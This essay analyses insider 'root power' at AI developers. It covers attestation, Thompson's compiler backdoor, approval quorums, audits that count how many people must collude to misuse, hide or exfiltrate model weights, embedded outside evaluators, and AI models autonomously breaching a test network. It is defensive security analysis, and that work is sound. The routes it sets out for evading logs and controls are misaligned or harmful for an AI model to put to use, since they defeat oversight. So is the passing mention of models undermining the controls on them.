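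The result follows largely from the setup, since the researchers approved both programs themselves and allowed one to keep data. They don't claim that Apple does this. Real PCC servers erase their storage keys at every restart, and researchers can inspect the released programs, so it would be harder for a dishonest program to keep data there. The experiment shows why the log is useful only if somebody examines what is on it.

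#### More suppliers

In June, Apple announced that it was extending PCC to Google's data centers, using Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. For components that could leak user data, Apple says hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software. Husain and Nguyen note that the move also means users have to trust more companies.

Both points can be right. Suppose two vendors each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious compromise in a given year. The risk is 0.01 percent if an attacker has to compromise both to fake an attestation, but 1.99 percent if compromising either one would expose the data directly. Adding a vendor reduces the risk only where the attacker would need to compromise that vendor as well as the others.

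### Thompson's compiler

Even careful reviewers may be looking at the wrong thing. Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) demonstrated this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which described a flaw he had planted in a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run.

A compiler for the C language is often written in C, so each version translates the next. Thompson showed that this lets a compiler pass on information that its source no longer contains. To add the symbol for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the tab's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. After that, the source can use the symbol alone, because the compiled program already converts it to 11.

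He used the same property to hide an attack:

- He changed the compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed.
- He then made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes whenever it translated itself.
- After compiling this version once and installing it, he could delete both changes from the source.

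The clean source now produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program, "with no trace in source anywhere." Thompson warned that the same trick could work in other programs that process code, and even in microcode, the instructions inside a processor, where it would be almost impossible to find.

His lesson applies to Nitro's review process, because engineers approve source code but the servers run the programs the pipeline builds from it. Whoever controls the pipeline's compiler may therefore belong to a sufficient set without submitting a change for review. Apple's practice of publishing its compiled programs helps because researchers can examine what its servers run, although this is much slower than reading source code.

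Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." By that standard, no company could trust any of its systems, since none writes all its own compilers and microcode. David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation describes a more useful response, which is to test the compiler. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the builds are reproducible and the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program will match it exactly. To defeat this test, an attacker would generally have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

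Wheeler's test doesn't remove trust in toolmakers, but it replaces trust in one with trust that two unrelated ones haven't both been compromised.

### Systems that control each other

The third and fourth premises do not account for a chain that forms a loop. Suppose the example company sets up a second identity provider for its cluster, with two super-administrators of its own, and requires each provider's team to approve changes to the other's rules. The office team and the cluster team then limit each other, so the chain is finite but has no end.

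A small change to the argument can fix this. We can draw an arrow from each group to the group that limits it, and then merge every loop into a single point. The new diagram has no loops, so following its arrows must eventually lead to a point with no arrow leading out. That point may be one person or several groups that limit only each other. At the example company, it is the two teams together.

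Everything depends on whether each team can override the other or only block it.

| Arrangement | Smallest group that can change everything | What happens if one team is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Either team can override the other | Any one of the six people | The other team can repair both systems |
| Each team needs the other's approval | Two people, one from each team | Nobody can change either system |
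| Any two of the six must agree | Any two people | The other team can carry on |

The first arrangement is worse than leaving the systems separate, because every super-administrator gains power over both. The second protects well against misuse but risks the lockout that Entra customers face when every top administrator needs an approval and nobody can give it. To avoid that, the company would probably give a vendor a way to intervene. If the vendor could do so without the teams' consent, it would hold root power on its own.

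The loop also has to hold for the machines that run the approval programs. If both programs ran in the company's AWS organization, one administrator in the management account might be able to alter both.

A quorum, such as the group of people who must cooperate to use the DNS root key, is a simpler way to end the chain with a group. The chain still ends there, as the argument says, but no single member can act alone. The operators of DNS servers also choose which root key their software accepts, so enough of them could replace a key whose holders misused it. This would be slow and disruptive, but the possibility gives the quorum a reason to behave that no rule inside the system provides.

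### What an AI developer could fix in place

An AI developer differs from these examples because it changes its code every day and its most valuable asset is a file that it can move. Even if the example company built a safety monitor that nobody could change, an administrator could copy the weights to another cluster and run the model there without the monitor.

Fixed rules are therefore useful only if leaving the system is hard. A developer can make it harder by keeping the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to machines that pass an attestation check showing they run approved software. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes machine images that can shut out the customer's own staff as well as AWS's. An administrator at the example company could start a different machine that she could log in to, but it would fail the check and wouldn't receive the key.

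She would then try to change the list of approved software. If the list were an ordinary setting in the company's AWS account, the management account might let her change it, and the encryption would give little protection. The company could instead require approval from two internal teams and an outside organization. The outside organization would never receive the weights, and its only power would be to refuse a change. Leaving aside the makers of the hardware and the key service, the smallest group that could change the list would be three people instead of one.

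This would suit the machines that answer customers' requests better than those used for research. A program that serves a finished model can be small and may go weeks without a change, so reviewers could examine each version properly. Researchers constantly write new code that works with decrypted weights, and such code can often copy them. If three people had to approve 200 experiments a day, they would soon stop reading the requests. For research, it makes more sense to enforce fixed rules at the edge of the cluster, where data leaves.

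A limit on the speed of outgoing data is especially useful there because it also slows an attempt to move the weights to a system without such a limit. If changing the limit required physical access to the equipment, an administrator working remotely couldn't raise it.

The functions that can bear a fixed rule are mostly those where a mistaken rule would do little harm.

| Function | Could its rules be fixed? | Reason |
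|---|---|---|
| Keeping access logs for a minimum period | Yes | Too long a period mainly wastes storage |
| Recording each model's hash with an outside organization | Yes | The company can add a correction without changing old entries |
| Sending an outsider an alert when the approval rules change | Mostly | The recipient may change, but the duty to send the alert need not |
| Limiting how fast data leaves the research cluster | Mostly | A mistaken limit delays work until someone visits the equipment |
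| Approving software that may decrypt weights for customers | Only the procedure | The software itself needs security updates |
| Deciding what safety monitoring looks for | No | Models and methods of misuse keep changing |
| Deciding which employees have access | No | People join, leave and change jobs |
| Writing the training code | No | Changing it is the researchers' work |

For the last three functions, the company could still set rules for who must approve a change and where the record goes. It would have to choose these rules carefully, because a procedure that blocks an urgent security fix could do more damage than the insider it was meant to stop.

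An executive who can't get the old weights out could still order a new cluster and train another model there without the old restrictions. Today that would take a great deal of money and many employees, some of whom might object. It would be easier to do quietly if AI systems took over most of the research, as Forethought's scenario assumes. A rule built into the chips could cover the new cluster too, but the chipmaker would then decide who could change the rule.

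## What trust remains and how to measure it

Since someone can always change the last rule, a company can't get rid of root power, but it can count how many people would have to cooperate to misuse it. The people and organizations who could still do so after all controls are in place make up the residual trust. Three numbers describe it:

- The misuse number is the size of the smallest group that can misuse root power at all.
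- The concealment number is the size of the smallest group that can misuse it without anyone else finding out.
- The permanent-harm number is the size of the smallest group that can use it to do something nobody can undo, such as copying the model weights to a computer outside the company.

The misuse number is never larger than the other two, because hidden or permanent misuse is still misuse.

Another measure is time to detection, which is how long after misuse begins someone outside the group with the authority to stop it finds out. The worst case is more useful than the average, because an insider can choose to act when detection is slowest, such as on a holiday weekend.

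### Drawing the routes

The audit method described earlier finds everything that one account can reach. To find groups of accounts that together can reach root power, an auditor draws an attack tree, which shows each route as steps joined by "and" or "or". For example, recovering the root user of the AWS management account requires the root email inbox *and* the registered phone, while getting into the inbox requires its password *or* control of the domain.

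The auditor then works upward from the individual steps:

1. For each step, list the people who could carry it out alone.
2. Where "or" joins two steps, keep both lists, because either is enough.
3. Where "and" joins them, combine one group from each list, counting anyone who appears in both only once.
4. At the top, find the smallest group.

Counting each person only once lowers the total from two to one when the same employee has both the inbox and the phone.

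A computer can also test every possible small group of employees. A company of 1,000 has about 167 million groups of three or fewer, which is a manageable number. Testing much larger groups is impractical, but a company that had ruled out every group of three would be doing unusually well.

If the auditor misses a route, the true number may be lower than the calculated one but can't be higher, so the company can claim at most the calculated number.

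### The example company's numbers

Suppose the goal is full control of the AWS organization that holds the weights. Each of the four super-administrators, three pipeline maintainers and five help-desk employees can get it alone. So can the marketing employee who manages the domain, because the identity provider accepts control of the domain as proof when an administrator is locked out, and an office manager who can open the safe that contains the emergency account's login. That makes 14 people. The log archive is in the same organization, so any of them can also delete the logs, and all three numbers are therefore one.

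The company then makes four changes:

- Changing the access rules, or resetting a super-administrator's login, takes two of the four super-administrators. Changing this requirement also takes two.
- Super-administrators have root power for only an hour at a time, on request.
- The pipeline's account can assign only the few roles it needs, so the maintainers and the help desk no longer have a route to root power.
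- Logs go to write-once storage in a separate AWS organization. A log custodian runs it and gets an alert if logs stop arriving.

The misuse number is still one, because either of two people can act alone. The marketing employee can use the domain to recover two super-administrators' accounts, then request a change with one and approve it with the other. The office manager can use the emergency account, which works without approval.

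Even so, only two people can now act alone, down from 14. The misuse number doesn't reflect this improvement, so an auditor should also report how many groups of the smallest size there are.

Either of these two people would need the log custodian to stay silent to avoid being found out, so the number of people needed to conceal misuse rises to two. The number needed to cause permanent harm stays at one, because the weights could be gone before the custodian reads the alert. Granting administrator rights only temporarily changes none of the numbers, because an insider with permission can do the harm within an hour.

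Next, the company splits the emergency login between one person who has the hardware key and another who knows its PIN. It splits the registrar login in the same way and moves to a registrar that has no manual account recovery. The misuse number is now two. Nine pairs of people can still get full control:

- Any of the six possible pairs of super-administrators.
- The two people who share the registrar login.
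- The two people who share the emergency login.
- The two people who control the root user's inbox and phone.

These ten people could form 45 pairs, so one pair in five is enough.

Finally, the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so copying the weights now takes weeks. Only a network engineer can raise the limit. The thieves would need either the engineer to raise it or the custodian to keep quiet about the copying, so the permanent-harm number becomes three.

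### People with the same boss

So far, we have counted each person separately, assuming that each decides independently. At FTX, if the SEC's account is right, one man's orders were enough to get several engineers to change the code. A cautious auditor can therefore count everyone who takes orders from the same boss as one person.

Suppose the four super-administrators and the network engineer report to the head of infrastructure, and the log custodian reports to the head of security. The table shows how the numbers change.

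| Arrangement | Misuse | Concealment | Permanent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary super-administrators | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With two-person approval, temporary elevation, a limited pipeline and separate logs | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| With the registrar and emergency logins split as well | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| With a limit on outgoing data as well | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, counting each department as one person | 1 | 2 | 1 |
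| The same, counting the whole company as one person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with an outside organization as log custodian | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with a second outside organization's approval needed on every route | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If each department counts as one person, the number of people needed to cause permanent harm falls from three to one, because the head of infrastructure can order two super-administrators to copy the weights and the network engineer to raise the limit. The company could prevent this by moving the engineer to another department, which costs almost nothing.

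Counting the whole company as one person is pessimistic, since employees can refuse an order or report it, but it identifies the controls that would still work if no employee did either. Moving the log custodian outside the company raises the number of people needed to conceal misuse to two, without delaying anyone's work. Raising the number needed to commit misuse is harder, because every route must require an outsider. If two employees could still open the emergency account on their own, the chief executive could order them to, and the number would go back to one.

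### How quickly someone has to notice

The permanent-harm number depends on time as well as people:

data lost = copying speed × (time to detection + time to respond)

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, the alert reaches the custodian after an hour, and cutting the connection takes another 30 minutes. At 100 megabytes a second, the thieves get 540 gigabytes, or 27 percent of the weights. At one megabyte a second, they get 5.4 gigabytes, or about 0.3 percent.

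If the custodian reads alerts only in the morning, a theft that starts at midnight will be over by then at the higher speed, but even a slow response would stop it at the lower speed. A company can measure its detection time by having someone make a harmless, unannounced change to the access rules and timing how long it takes anyone to object.

### Who is left

With every measure in place, these parties could still misuse root power over the example company's systems:

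- The approving group, meaning any set of people whose approvals are enough.
- AWS, which can replace the software beneath every account and decides who gets a lost account back.
- The identity vendor, because AWS accepts whatever the vendor's key has signed.
- The suppliers of other software and hardware, such as compilers, automatic updates and processors.
- The people who can replace the staff, which includes the chief executive, the board, and sometimes a buyer or liquidator.

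An auditor usually can't tell how many people at a provider would have to cooperate to misuse its access. AWS's review process for its Nitro servers appears to require three, an author and two reviewers, but the number is lower if someone can change the process alone. If each organization counts as one person, the misuse number is one for anything AWS runs, because AWS can act alone whatever the example company does internally. Auditors should therefore report separate figures for insiders and providers. Otherwise, the combined figure would stay at one even if the company improved its internal controls.

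Leaving AWS would not remove the need for trust, because the company would then have to trust its own data-center staff and their suppliers. If a different provider holds the decryption keys, someone would need access through both providers to read the weights in storage. This helps less when a model is running, since whoever controls the machine may be able to read the decrypted weights.

#### Controls on the providers' own staff

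Cloud providers limit their employees' access to customers' systems. AWS's Nitro servers, for example, have no administrator login. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox makes support engineers wait for a customer's approval before seeing its data. Google Cloud's Access Approval works similarly, and its Access Transparency gives customers a log of what Google's staff did and why. Customers have to turn these features on, and both companies make exceptions for some emergencies and legal demands.

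Customer approval adds one person to any route that goes through a support engineer, but nobody to a route through a flaw in the provider's software, such as the one that let an outsider act as a Global Administrator for almost any Entra customer. The customer also has to trust that the log of access by the provider's staff is complete, because the provider writes it. If the provider also develops rival models, its leaders have a motive to seek access, so it matters whether cloud executives count as insiders, which is disputed.

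### Evaluators who work inside the company

An outside evaluator could raise the concealment number if it is free to report what it finds and either sees what administrators do or holds records they can't change. Two AI developers brought outside evaluators into their offices in late 2026, but neither arrangement clearly meets these conditions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer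 data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can withhold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than the one it had announced. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed.

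OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that give them some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, partly trained models and monitoring systems. But the monitoring is of AI models:

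- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring again.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
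- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which are the models most relevant to the fear that an executive could secretly misuse AI. However, the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors get information that doesn't depend on the chief executive.

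According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an employee told Apollo about an improper order, readers might therefore learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

The published terms don't mention logs of administrators' actions or provide for an evaluator to keep copies of them elsewhere. METR's team at Anthropic might be able to ask for such logs, since it has broad access and employees are encouraged to talk to it openly. But the team uses Anthropic's laptops, so Anthropic's own administrators could presumably limit what it sees. On the public evidence, these evaluators don't raise the concealment number, but they give a worried employee someone to tell.

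*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The paper also quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of irrevocable authority would be decisive if METR were supposed to block decisions. It matters less for detection, where an evaluator needs only information and the freedom to publish, and where abruptly ending its access would warn outsiders. The social ties are a more serious problem for detection, because a friend of the person under suspicion might hesitate to speak up, much as a subordinate might.

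NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's program falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz agrees that the program doesn't fulfil chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access, but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

Evaluators would be much more useful against misuse of root power if the developer used them as external witnesses, sending them an hourly hash of its administrator logs and an automatic alert whenever someone changes the approval rules. These messages would contain little to redact and little that a thief could use, which matters because evaluators are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data.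 METR believes no sensitive information was obtained in either case.

### Cheaper break-ins

The numbers above count willing people, but an intruder could take over their accounts instead, and recent tests suggest that AI is making this easier. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the UK institute's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security controls than its earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

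GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate under those conditions were below about 78 percent.

The test conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to take over an AI developer's network. But thieves who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer's own staff may already be able to do so. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says organizations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin,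 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

A second approver gives less protection as break-ins become easier. Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance of taking over any one super-administrator's account, independently of the others. Requiring approval from two particular accounts cuts the intruder's chance to 1 percent, a tenfold reduction. If AI raises the chance for each account to 50 percent, requiring both cuts it only to 25 percent, a twofold reduction.

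If one system manages both approvers' laptops, an auditor should count their accounts as one, just as for two employees with the same boss. An emergency login split between a hardware key in a safe and a memorized PIN is harder to steal remotely, because someone has to take the key from the safe in person.
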